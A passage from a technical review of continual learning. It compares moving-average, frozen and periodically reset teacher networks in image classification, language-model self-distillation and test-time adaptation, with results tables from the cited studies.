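Distillation clearly helped only with plain replay on Split-CIFAR100, where both networks gained about 5 points of accuracy. In the other three cases, the working model's accuracy changed by 2 points or less, which is within the variation between runs, and the averaged copy lost 3 to 5 points. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues did not consider the gains reliable enough for their main results.

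Even where distillation helped, a simpler change achieved nearly the same accuracy. Raising β from 0.99 to 0.999 without distillation lifted the averaged copy's accuracy with plain replay on Split-CIFAR100 to 18.3%, close to the 19.0% it reached with distillation.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that distillation harms the averaged copy by making the past versions of the working model too similar. Averaging helps partly because different versions make different mistakes, and a loss that pulls each new version towards the average reduces those differences. Consistent with this explanation, the copy's lead over the working model shrank from 8–10 points to about 6 in the three unsuccessful cases and stayed at about 4 in the successful one. But the lead could also have shrunk for another reason, such as the copy passing its own errors back to the working model.

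### A slow teacher that helped consistently

Michel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning*, had much more success in a similar online setting. They also used a teacher with β = 0.99. Their loss for an image x and a randomly altered copy x′ is

cross-entropy of the student on x′ + (λ/2) × KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + (λ/2) × KL(teacher on x′, student on x′)

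Here the student is the working model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. In this method, called two-view distillation, the student therefore has to match the teacher's answers to both the altered image and the original.

Michel and colleagues set λ to 5.5 and used a temperature of 4, which divides the class scores by 4 before the softmax. This makes the probabilities less extreme, so the student learns more from how the teacher ranks the unlikely classes. Unlike CLS-ER, the method distils on new images as well as stored ones. It makes its final predictions with a third set of weights, halfway between the student's and the teacher's.

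They compared this with two other uses of an averaged network. The first, used earlier by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, makes predictions with the moving-average network. The second, SDP (Koh and colleagues, 2023), trains the student to match the features of a slowly changing teacher instead of its outputs. The table shows final accuracy in percent when each method is added to plain replay. Split-CIFAR10 had 5 tasks, CIFAR-100 had 10 and Tiny-ImageNet had 20.

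| Method | CIFAR-10, 1,000 images stored | CIFAR-100, 1,000 stored | CIFAR-100, 5,000 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 10,000 stored | ImageNet100, 10,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 63.0 | 23.0 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 36.7 |
| SDP | 65.9 | 28.5 | 41.2 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| Answering with the average | 70.2 | 30.0 | 46.8 | 30.0 | 40.1 |
| Slow teacher | 74.3 | 38.5 | 52.1 | 38.3 | 44.9 |

Unlike in CLS-ER, the student itself gained most of the benefit. On CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images, the student alone scored 51.2%, 13.1 points more than plain replay. The teacher alone scored 49.4%, and averaging the two sets of weights raised accuracy to 52.1%. Michel and colleagues suggest that the teacher was less accurate because it must change slowly to retain performance on old tasks, but that it could still make the student more stable.

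The method also worked when neighbouring tasks overlapped in time, with no clear boundary between them. It improved replay on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images from 39.1% to 51.8%. The slow teacher also helped most other replay methods, with some exceptions. On ImageNet100 with overlapping tasks, it made OCM, a method that encourages new and old images to have informative features, slightly worse at all three buffer sizes.

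The best distillation weight depends on how fast the teacher changes. Michel and colleagues fitted this formula to a search on CIFAR-100:

λ = 4.5 × log₁₀(1 − β) + 14.5

The formula gives λ = 10 for β = 0.9, 5.5 for β = 0.99 and 1 for β = 0.999. A fast teacher stays close to the student, so their outputs differ little and the distillation loss needs a larger weight to have much effect. The formula can't hold for very slow teachers, since it gives a weight of zero at β ≈ 0.9994 and negative weights beyond that.

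Zhou, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Perturbing to Preserve*, reran the method and found a similar gain. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images, adding the teacher raised replay's accuracy from 25.1% to 37.5% and cut average forgetting from 12.4 to 9.7 points. They then added a loss that trains the network to keep its answers to stored images when its weights are slightly disturbed, which raised accuracy to 39.9% and cut forgetting to 8.9 points. Replay with this loss but no teacher reached 35.5%, so a second network was not needed for much of the gain.

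### The test with a frozen teacher

Michel and colleagues also tested snapshot teachers to see how much teacher quality matters. They split CIFAR-100 into only two tasks and stored 5,000 images. Plain replay reached 49.0% accuracy. Distillation from a snapshot taken at the end of the first task raised this to 50.7%, but the standard deviation between runs was over 4 points. A snapshot from a network that had made five passes through the first task raised accuracy to 54.6%.

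This supports their argument that a network trained online is a poor teacher at the end of a task because it hasn't finished learning. An online learner sees each image only once, so it couldn't produce the better snapshot.

The test doesn't show that a moving teacher is better than a frozen one. It included no moving average, and its distillation weight was 0.01, compared with 5.5 in the main experiments. For language models, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a moving-average teacher did better in a direct comparison.

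### Why did similar methods give different results?

Both online studies used β = 0.99, so the decay itself can't explain the disagreement. The form of the distillation loss can't explain it either, because cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities differs from KL divergence only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so the two give the student the same gradient at the same temperature.

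Several other settings did differ:

| Setting | Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues | Michel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Slimmed-down ResNet-18 | Full ResNet-18 |
| Images in each update | New and stored in equal shares | 10 new, up to 64 stored |
| CIFAR-100 tasks | 20, with about 220 updates each | 10, with about 500 updates each |
| Random alterations to images | With RAR only | With all methods |
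| Distillation weight | Not reported | 5.5 |
| Temperature | Not reported | 4 |

Two-view distillation explains only a small part of the difference. When Michel and colleagues gave the teacher only the altered image, the student reached 47.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images, which is 3.3 points less than with both views but almost 10 points more than plain replay. Random alterations alone don't explain the difference either, because RAR also used them and gained nothing from distillation.

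The distillation weight is a more plausible cause. Michel and colleagues searched for a good combination of weight and decay, and their formula suggests that the best weight varies a lot with the decay, so an unsuitable weight could have spoiled the earlier attempt. The weight probably wasn't just too small, because distillation would then have left the averaged copy almost unchanged instead of lowering its score by up to 5 points.

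Temperature makes the weights harder to compare. Raising it from 1 to 4 can reduce the distillation gradient by a factor of up to about 16 unless the loss includes a correction, so a weight of 5.5 at temperature 4 may act more like a weight of 0.3 at temperature 1.

The amount of replay may also matter. In the experiments by Michel and colleagues, up to 86% of the images in each update came from the buffer. By the end of each task's 500 updates, weights from before the task made up less than 1% of the teacher, so its knowledge of old tasks must have come mainly from replay during the current task. Heavier replay should produce a more accurate teacher, and the snapshot test suggests that teacher accuracy matters.

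No experiment has separated these causes by changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark probably isn't the whole explanation, since both studies used CIFAR-100 and images from ImageNet. The results so far show that a slow teacher can improve the working model substantially, but they don't show that it will do so without careful tuning.

### Did the features drift less?

Michel and colleagues measured how far a single update moved the features of stored old images, much as Caccia and colleagues had done in 2022.

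With plain replay on CIFAR-100, the slow teacher made this drift much lower and steadier throughout training. It also greatly reduced drift for ER-ACE and for GSA, which adjusts gradients to help separate classes from different tasks. The reduction was smaller for DER++ and for DVC, which trains the network to respond similarly to different views of an image. The teacher did not reduce drift for OCM.

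The results are curves rather than tabulated values, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The measure also has three weaknesses.

Unlike Caccia and colleagues, Michel and colleagues did not divide each feature vector by its length, so their measure would also fall if distillation merely shortened the vectors.

It also covers only one update at a time, and small steps can add up to more movement than large ones. Over 500 updates, steps of 0.01 in a constant direction move a feature vector by 5, while steps of 0.03 in random directions typically move it by only about 0.7. A slow teacher could therefore smooth out the random movement and leave the lasting drift almost unchanged.

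Finally, the measurements use stored images, and the student trains directly to match the teacher on those images. The features of unseen images from earlier tasks may have moved more.

The next table shows drift and three measures of accuracy on CIFAR-100, first without the slow teacher and then with it. The nearest-mean classifier ignores the output layer. Both accuracy columns are for 1,000 stored images, while backward transfer and drift are for 5,000. Backward transfer is the change, in percentage points, in accuracy on old tasks since the network learned them.

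| Method | Accuracy, output layer | Accuracy, nearest-mean | Backward transfer | Effect on drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 23.0 → 38.5 | 29.0 → 31.5 | −16.7 → +8.2 | Large reduction |
| ER-ACE | 27.4 → 37.0 | 28.1 → 34.2 | −3.0 → +8.6 | Large reduction |
| GSA | 29.7 → 40.1 | 32.6 → 36.2 | −4.9 → −2.5 | Large reduction |
| DER++ | 22.8 → 32.1 | 26.6 → 28.7 | −27.5 → −10.4 | Smaller reduction |
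| DVC | 19.5 → 27.0 | 21.1 → 27.4 | −32.5 → −20.9 | Smaller reduction |
| OCM | 29.1 → 37.1 | 29.3 → 31.6 | −5.0 → +14.0 | No reduction |

Drift and forgetting don't match closely. DVC had by far the lowest drift of the six methods, with or without the teacher, but also the most negative backward transfer. With the teacher, OCM improved by 8 points and had the highest backward transfer, although its features drifted as much as without it. The slow teacher must therefore help in some way other than reducing how far features move from one update to the next.

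Positive backward transfer means that accuracy on old tasks was higher at the end of training than just after the network trained on them. This is possible in online training because the network hasn't fully learned a task when the next one begins, and replay can continue to improve accuracy on the earlier task.

But backward transfer can also rise because the network learns each task less well at first. Under the usual definition, the figures for plain replay imply that accuracy on a task just after learning it averaged about 53% without the teacher and 45% with it. The student therefore seems to have learned new tasks more slowly but kept improving on them later. With OCM, this initial accuracy also fell by about 8 points. With the other four methods, it changed little or rose, so the teacher doesn't always slow learning.

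Training against a slow teacher might make the student worse at new tasks. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* reports this effect in a network whose old features were tied to their earlier positions. A slow teacher is less restrictive, because its targets move as the student learns.

### How much of the gain is in the features?

With plain replay and 1,000 stored images, the slow teacher raised the output layer's accuracy by 15.5 points but the nearest-mean classifier's by only 2.5. The nearest-mean classifier was 6 points more accurate than the output layer without the teacher and 7 points less accurate with it.

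Michel and colleagues conclude that the slow teacher removes a bias in the output layer, probably because the distillation loss acts directly on that layer's scores. They also found that the network assigned fewer images from earlier tasks to the classes of the last task. Some of the gain clearly didn't require better features, since a different classifier could recover 6 points from the features learned with plain replay.

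The remaining 9.5 points are harder to attribute. The output layer reached 38.5% on the same features that gave the nearest-mean classifier only 31.5%, so those features contained useful information that the class averages missed. The features of plain replay might have contained similar information that neither classifier used. The averages were also imprecise, because 1,000 stored images is only ten per class. Fitting a new output layer on all the old training images, for models trained with and without the slow teacher, would give a better answer.

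The share of the gain that comes from better features also varies by method. Nearest-mean accuracy rose by about 6 points for ER-ACE and DVC, so their features evidently became easier to separate. This rise accounted for most of DVC's gain.

SDP is also relevant here because it makes the student match the teacher's features directly. If a slow teacher helped mainly by keeping features steadier, SDP should do about as well as distillation on outputs. With plain replay on CIFAR-100 and 5,000 stored images, SDP added only 3.1 points, compared with 14.1 for the method by Michel and colleagues. Added to GSA, SDP reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 40.2% to 51.4% on ImageNet100, almost as high as the 52.4% from output distillation.

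This comparison is weak evidence against matching features, because SDP also uses a different kind of moving average and Michel and colleagues ran it themselves as a competitor to their own method. A fairer test would use the same teacher and tuning and change only whether the student matches features or outputs.

### What happens just after the boundary?

None of these papers reports the minimum accuracy of a student trained against a slow teacher, or how quickly that student recovers after a task boundary. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured worst-case accuracy after every batch, but only for runs without distillation. The other studies report final accuracy, accuracy at the ends of tasks, or overall forgetting, any of which could improve even if accuracy initially dropped just as far after a boundary.

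The published results for CLS-ER set an upper limit on the working model's minimum accuracy. With 200 stored images on Split-CIFAR10, its accuracy on the second task was 92.7% just after learning it, 23.0% at the end of the third task and 15.4% at the end of the fourth. Its lowest end-of-task scores on the first four tasks average 33%, and more frequent tests could lower this figure but not raise it. The same calculation gives 68% for the stable model, which is a running average of the working model's weights. Even with two slow teachers, the working model was therefore far less stable than this running average.

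The tradeoff was that the stable model learned more slowly. At the end of training, it scored 41.2% on the last task, while the working model scored 98.1%.

There is reason to expect a slow teacher to give some protection at the boundary. The earlier derivation showed that it could not resist the first step, but assumed that it had caught up with the student. CLS-ER's stable model hasn't caught up, since about a fifth of its weights come from before the task that just ended. In online training, the student is usually still changing when the next task begins, so it also differs from its average. Distillation can then produce a gradient from the first step, although this gradient may be too small or point in an unhelpful direction.

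Michel and colleagues observed lower and steadier drift with plain replay, which also suggests that the sudden movements at task boundaries became smaller. But they did not measure accuracy at those moments, and the network could misclassify just as many old images even if its features moved less.

Zhou and colleagues define a measure that could help fill this gap. Their K-step forgetting rate is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at one moment and incorrectly K updates later. With K at 50 and 100, the rate often rose sharply soon after new data arrived. They use it to show that online learners forget quickly, not to measure how much a slow teacher helps. To test the teacher's effect at the boundary directly, researchers could compare the rate for the same student with and without a slow teacher and record how long accuracy takes to return to its earlier level.

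## Should the reference model be frozen, moving or reset?

A frozen reference model can't pick up errors from the working model, but it can't learn anything either. If the working model trains to match it, the reference may limit how far the working model can improve. A moving reference picks up both the working model's progress and its mistakes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of language models that learn from copies of themselves, describes how freezing the teacher's weights limits performance, while updating them as fast as the student's leaves the student without a stable reference. A compromise is to occasionally reset one of the networks to an earlier state.

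The most direct evidence comes from language models, because Michel and colleagues did not compare their snapshot teachers with a moving average under the same settings.

### Why a moving teacher can improve without limit, or get worse without limit

In these language-model experiments, the teacher is usually a copy of the student that also sees a hint, such as a worked answer. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the hint.

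Suppose the hint raises the log-odds of a certain word by c, and each update moves the student a tenth of the way to its target:

student ← student + 0.1 × (teacher + c − student)

Here "student" and "teacher" are the log-odds that each network gives the word without a hint. Both start at zero. The table shows the student value after 1,000 updates, in multiples of c.

| Teacher | Student's log-odds |
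|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 |
| Moving average, β = 0.999 | 2 |
| Moving average, β = 0.99 | 10 |
| Fresh copy of the student every 10 updates | 65 |
| The student itself | 100 |

With a frozen teacher, the student learns the effect of the hint once and then stops, but with a moving teacher the effect keeps accumulating. If c is 1 and the word starts at a probability of 50%, its probability rises to 73% with the frozen teacher, 88% with the slowest average, and nearly 100% with the other three.

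These figures come from the formula, which keeps c constant. In practice, a hint should add little once the student knows the answer. But a side effect may persist, with the teacher always writing a little more confidently than the student because it can see the answer, however confident the student becomes.

### Learning new skills from demonstrations

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used this arrangement to teach new skills to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The teacher receives a question and an expert's answer, but the student receives only the question. The student generates a response, and at every token (a word or part of a word) training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's probabilities for the same text. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the expert's text, so the model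 is never trained to recover from its own mistakes.

The new skills were answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool for a request, and reasoning about medicine. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by averaging accuracy over six general benchmarks, where the original model scored 65.5%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Skill | New skill, before training | New skill, fine-tuning | New skill, self-distillation | General, fine-tuning | General, self-distillation |
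|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation still caused some forgetting that the averages don't show. After chemistry training, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with self-distillation, compared with a fall to 35.3% with fine-tuning.

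When one model was trained on the three skills in turn, fine-tuning made it worse at each skill as soon as training on the next one began. Self-distillation largely preserved the earlier skills but took about 2.5 times as much computation. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better.

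The teacher in these experiments was a moving average with β between 0.95 and 0.99. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a frozen copy of the original model and the student itself. The frozen teacher gave stable training but a worse final result, which they attribute to its not reflecting what the student had learned. Training became unstable when the student was its own teacher, because small random changes in its token probabilities also changed its targets, and this feedback amplified them. The moving average smoothed out these changes while still following the student's progress. They show the comparison as a plot, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

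The frozen teacher's disadvantage on tool use is a little surprising. The original model solved only 42% of the examples alone but 100% with a demonstration, so a student that matched this teacher perfectly would have had almost no room to improve. The disadvantage may arise because the student starts to write responses that the original model would never have produced, and the frozen teacher's probabilities are a poorer guide for such text.

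The moving average also accounts for only part of the good results. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the student on text written by the demonstration-guided teacher instead of the student's own responses, it did worse on tool use than with the full method.

### Conflicting results with other models

Some later studies also favour a moving teacher. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), which trained an image generator for 500 steps, a frozen teacher did about as well as a moving one at first but levelled off sooner. A decay of 0.999 worked best, 0.99 was slightly worse, and 0.9 badly damaged the images. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trained language models to share private information only where appropriate, found that a fixed teacher became outdated and that using the current student as the teacher was unstable. It settled on β = 0.999. Tang and colleagues found that removing the teacher made their language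 model stop its internal computation too early and lose accuracy. A fixed teacher prevented the worst of this but did not match a moving average.

Others found that a frozen teacher was better. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared a frozen teacher with a moving-average teacher at β = 0.95. The moving teacher made the student's responses much shorter and its performance worse. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which then trains the student to be even more confident. In the formula above, a moving teacher would amplify this kind of persistent side effect.

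*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to extend its safeguards from widely used languages to others. A frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability. With a moving teacher at β = 0.99, general ability fell and safety improved marginally on one benchmark. At β = 0.95, both safety and general ability collapsed. *D-OPSD* (2026), another study of image generators, reports that a frozen teacher was stable and effective, while a moving one needed a decay close to 1.

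The decay β explains part of the disagreement. If the average in *PE-OPSD* updates at every step, the original weights still make up 61% of it after 500 steps with β = 0.999, but less than 1% with β = 0.99. The best moving teacher in that study used β = 0.999 and was therefore mostly the original model. With β = 0.95, the mean age of the weights is only 19 updates, so the teacher follows the student closely.

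But Shenfeld and colleagues succeeded with similarly fast averages, so the decay can't be the whole explanation. What the student has to learn also matters. In the multilingual study, the original model already had the safeguards it was supposed to pass on, so updating the teacher had little benefit and risked making it worse.

Evidence on periodic updates is also mixed. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) replaced the teacher with a copy of the student every ten steps and froze it in between. In mathematics training, this raised the average over five benchmarks from 71.88% with a frozen teacher to 72.94%. The paper argues that a moving average introduces small fluctuations at every step, and that training on every token can reinforce them. But in *VISD* (2026), which trained models to reason about video, updating the teacher every ten steps led to much larger gradients and a lower final reward than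 using a moving average.

A copy replaced every ten steps is also a fast teacher, because its weights are only about five updates old on average. A longer interval might be safer, but neither of these two comparisons tests one. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that researchers have yet to compare the update rules systematically while giving every teacher the same hints.

### A theory of why old skills survive

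How quickly the teacher updates may matter less if the hints themselves limit what training changes. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a simplified model of reasoning in which the student is its own teacher, with no frozen or averaged copy.

They represent reasoning as a path through a network of states. States that differ only by routine manipulation form a cluster. Moves within a cluster are easy, and moves between clusters are the difficult steps the model has to learn. In each task, the model starts from a given state and must reach the right final cluster. In self-distillation, the teacher gets a hint that lists only the difficult steps on a correct path, whereas fine-tuning uses every step.

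Suppose a model in state P can move equally easily to Q, R or S. An old task requires a difficult step from R, and a new task requires one from Q. Fine-tuning on the new task repeatedly trains the model on the move from P to Q, which makes that move more likely and reaching R less likely. The model then fails at the old task even though it can still make the difficult step from R. The hint used in self-distillation contains only the step from Q, so training changes the probabilities of moves out of Q but not out of P.

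Uemura and Suzuki prove that both methods can learn a single task in this model. In a sequence of tasks, self-distillation can learn new tasks while preserving old ones, whereas fine-tuning can forget. Self-distillation also preserves some of the original model's errors. If there are K clusters with at most M correct exits each, and the original model leaves a cluster by a wrong exit with probability ε, the guarantee allows a failure rate on the order of K × M × ε.

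The proof depends on strong assumptions. The pretrained model must already handle the easy moves well and have a small chance of making each difficult one. More importantly, where tasks have overlapping inputs, they must require the same difficult moves, so they can conflict only over the easy ones. This excludes cases like class-incremental learning, where an image from a new class can look much like one from an old class but require a different answer.

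Their numerical experiments support the distinction between sparse updates and overwriting. But the theory doesn't explain why using the student as its own teacher was unstable in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. In the theory, hints identify exactly which steps to change, while a demonstration given to a real language model can affect every token it writes.

### A frozen reference that leaves room for the new task

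A frozen reference need not limit learning on a new task if the model learns that task from something else. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and images, on one new skill at a time: navigation, medical images or puzzles. The experiments covered three model sizes, with 600 training steps each, and measured ten other abilities before and after training.

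Average performance on the other abilities changed little, but some individual scores fell sharply. In the worst case, the score on a counting benchmark fell by 67% of its original value while other scores improved.

Their method, content-free anchoring, feeds the original model sequences of random tokens and records what it predicts after each token. The sequences have no meaning. As the working model learns from rewards, it also pays a penalty if its predictions on these sequences change:

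penalty = λ × average of [ weight × ‖ e(current) − e(original) ‖² ]

Here e is the average embedding of the next token, weighted by each token's probability. An embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a token, so switching to a token with a similar embedding incurs only a small penalty. The weights are largest where the original model spread its probability over a few plausible tokens. Kumar and colleagues record the original predictions only once, so they don't need to keep the original model in memory. The method adds about 11% to training time.

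For each of the nine combinations of skill and size, the largest loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%. Each of the other methods tested across the full set lost at least 36% on some benchmark. One of these also used a frozen copy of the original model, but compared predictions on the new task's prompts, so a frozen reference is not enough by itself. Comparing predictions on the new task restricts the model where it has to change, and may do little to protect abilities that those prompts don't use.

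Elastic weight consolidation also freezes its estimate of which weights matter, and it lost 94% on one benchmark. Kumar and colleagues calculate that within about 120 steps, training left the region where such an estimate is reliable. Content-free anchoring avoids this problem by comparing the actual predictions at every step.

In many tests, random tokens protected the model better than real examples did. With 1,280 sequences, the smallest model's worst loss after navigation training was 3.5% with random tokens and 14.1% with real examples. With 320 sequences, real examples did better.

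A smaller experiment compared random inputs with replay more directly. A small network learned to classify clothing images and then to tell odd digits from even ones. Its clothing accuracy fell from 88.7% to 16.7% without protection, but only to 86.6% with replay and 86.4% with random inputs. With the best of twelve methods that changed the optimiser or penalised weight movement, the network still labelled about half of the clothing images correctly.

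These results show that a frozen reference can protect old abilities without preventing new learning, but they don't compare it with a moving one. They also cover only one new skill per run. In a longer sequence, predictions recorded at the start wouldn't specifically protect skills learned later, so a developer would need to record new predictions after each task. Kumar and colleagues' theory also predicts that random inputs can't protect abilities that overlap closely with the new task, and that protecting these abilities requires relevant examples.

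### When the teacher supplies the only labels

A moving teacher is riskier when nothing outside the two networks can correct it. In continual test-time adaptation, a trained network keeps learning after deployment from unlabeled images that change over time, such as from foggy to snowy. The student trains on the teacher's predictions, and the teacher averages the student's weights, so errors the student learns can enter the teacher and return to the student as labels.

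*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, whose teacher is a moving average of the student's weights. When the original network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of that image, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). At each update, CoTTA also resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their original values.

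If each weight has a probability p of returning, the expected change per update is

p × (original weight − current weight)

On average, then, these partial resets act like a weak spring pulling each weight toward its original value, with the same stiffness for every weight. With a reset probability of p = 0.01 per update, about 63% of the weights return to their original values at least once in 100 updates. Partial resets therefore keep restoring the original weights' contribution, which only shrinks in an ordinary moving average.

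Tian and Lyu (2024), in *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, compared CoTTA with other methods on CIFAR-100 images with 15 kinds of corruption in succession. Without adaptation, the average error was 46.4%. CoTTA reduced it to 32.7%, but recomputing the network's normalisation statistics, with no teacher, was enough to reduce it to 35.4%. Without an anchor, an adapting network can deteriorate over the sequence. TENT, which trains a network to be more confident in its own predictions, had an error of 37.2% on the first corruption and 90.4% on the last, where CoTTA's was 33.9%.

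CoTTA's benefit depends on the type of image network. For a vision transformer, *MoASE++* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 34.8% with CoTTA and 35.4% without adaptation. The reset probability is also hard to choose. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* found that the best value varied between datasets, and that tuning it on one dataset brought only marginal gains on others.

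*CTTA-T* (2025), a method for text, resets part of the teacher instead, to avoid disturbing the weights that produce the answers.

### Full resets

A simpler option is to reset the whole network to its original state at regular intervals. *RDumb* (2023) found that every adaptation method it tested eventually collapsed on some long streams and did worse than a network that never adapted. Resetting the model periodically avoided collapse and beat the other methods, even where they were stable.

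Resets counter gradual decline, but they also erase what the network has usefully learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* shows that the accuracy of RDumb, which resets every 1,000 updates, drops sharply after each reset. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by choosing when to reset and which parts of the network to reset, and by recovering important knowledge afterwards.

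Short streams may not need resets. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods without resets on 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found no collapse. TENT's accuracy on one type of noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later. But the stream was only about a quarter as long as RDumb's interval between resets, and none of the three methods used a teacher, so the result is weak evidence about whether a teacher would slowly decline.

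### How much does the teacher contribute?

Tian and Lyu tried to protect the teacher by excluding some of its weights from each averaging step. They combined this selective averaging with a penalty on changes to the student's important weights and tested each part separately. The table gives average error in percent on corrupted versions of three datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
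|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.3 | 32.7 | 62.6 |
| Selective averaging of the teacher | 15.8 | 31.0 | 61.1 |
| Penalty on the student | 15.0 | 30.6 | 60.7 |
| Both | 14.8 | 30.1 | 59.9 |

Protecting the student directly with a penalty reduced the error more than selective averaging did. Selective averaging reduced it by 0.5 to 1.7 points by itself, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 points when the student already had its penalty.

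It is also unclear which weights the teacher preserved. Tian and Lyu say they kept the important ones, defined as those with high Fisher information. But their formula keeps the weights with the lowest values, and in the best setting these are only the bottom 3%. If they ran the formula as printed, the results don't support their explanation.

MoASE++ combines a moving-average teacher and partial resets with a set of small added networks that process strong and weak features separately. Zhang and colleagues tested it on labelling every pixel in street scenes with fog, darkness, rain and snow. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. CoTTA scored 58.6%. The added networks raised this to 62.0%, and an extra loss for matching the teacher raised it by only another 0.5 points, to 62.5%.

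The same loss helped more on corrupted CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 16.8% to 13.7%. On CIFAR-100, the error was 24.7% with a teacher decay of 0.998, 25.1% with 0.997 and 25.4% with 0.999. All these experiments used one random seed, so differences this small may be due to chance.

None of these ablations replaces the moving teacher with a frozen one, so they show that better use of a moving teacher can help, but not whether the benefit depends on its movement.

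### The cost of holding old features still

Si and Qin tested a frozen reference for features in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*. They divided 100 ImageNet classes into 20 tasks of five classes and trained a ResNet-18 on them in turn, with 300 stored images per class for replay. They provided the task identity of each test image. They trained ten networks for each condition.

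After the first task, they recorded the network's features for a fixed set of images from that task, at the last two of its four stages. During later tasks, they added a penalty:

replay loss + λ × average squared distance between current and recorded features

They divided the distances by the average size of the recorded features to make the two stages comparable. They measured final drift as 1 minus the average cosine similarity with the original features, and learning ability as the average of the best accuracy reached on each new task.

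Stronger penalties reduced drift without harming performance on the first task, but made the network worse at learning new ones. Si and Qin report these results only as curves, so the trade-off is clear but its size is hard to state. Replay alone had already preserved performance on the first task, so keeping its features from drifting impaired new learning with little apparent benefit.

Much of the drift the penalty suppressed was probably harmless. With replay alone, the similarities between different first-task images stayed fairly stable even as each image's features moved. After 19 further tasks, a score for this stability (1 means the similarities are unchanged) was still about 0.68 to 0.80 in the last three stages. The penalty resists all movement, including changes that preserve these similarities.

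Learning without Forgetting, which uses a snapshot teacher to constrain outputs instead of features, was less restrictive. It allowed moderate drift, retained old tasks better than unprotected training, and continued to learn new ones. Strong elastic weight consolidation almost froze the features and learned later tasks poorly. Si and Qin didn't match the strength of these methods, so this isn't a fair ranking. They also note that the feature penalty might restrict learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that a different kind of anchor might restrict it less.

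### When each kind of reference does better

A frozen reference works best when the original model already has the ability that training should preserve or pass on. Labels or rewards can then train the model on the new task, while the reference constrains it on other inputs. A frozen reference works less well when it is the main source of targets for a student that needs to surpass it, or when it holds in place features that need to change.

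A moving reference is more useful when the student keeps learning things worth preserving and a signal from outside the two models can correct their errors. Replay with true labels provides that signal, which may be why slowly updated references can work well in image classification. Without it, updating the reference more slowly only delays the spread of a persistent error from the student to the reference.

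Resets make most sense on long streams without reliable labels, where the risk of gradual collapse outweighs the loss of recent learning. When tasks are labelled and have clear boundaries, a developer can instead save a new snapshot after each task, provided that the network has finished learning that task and still performs well on earlier ones. Otherwise, the snapshot will preserve the incomplete learning or forgetting.

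A developer could use both a moving average to teach the current task and a frozen copy to protect older abilities on other inputs. CoTTA combines a moving teacher with a pull towards the original weights, but the experiments here don't test a moving teacher together with a frozen reference for the model's outputs across labelled task boundaries.

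## Can the drop be reduced without a teacher network?

The drop can be reduced without a teacher network. The optimiser from Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues makes it shallower, and ER-ACE protects old classes by leaving them out of part of the loss. Other methods restrict which weights can change, pull the weights back when they move too far, or choose the training data more carefully.

### Easing new classes in

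Harun and Kanan, in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023; final version 2024), tested two possible causes of the drop. One was the large loss that untrained class vectors produce when new classes arrive, and the other was leaving too much of the network free to change. Their network had 5.2 million weights and had already been trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It then learned 365 kinds of place in five sessions of 73 classes, with 600 updates per session. Half the images in each update were replayed, drawn from all earlier training images.

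Their method, SGM (stability gap mitigation), has four parts:

- Each new class vector starts as the average feature vector of that class's images, each scaled to length 1, instead of as random numbers.
- Softer targets replace the usual targets of 1 and 0. For each class, SGM keeps a running average of the probabilities the network gives to its images. It raises the correct entry to 1, lowers the entry for a wrong top answer to 1/K (where K is the number of classes), and rescales the result to sum to 1.
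- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits changes below the output layer. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W. The product starts at zero, and SGM merges it into W after each session.
- The class vectors of old classes stay frozen.

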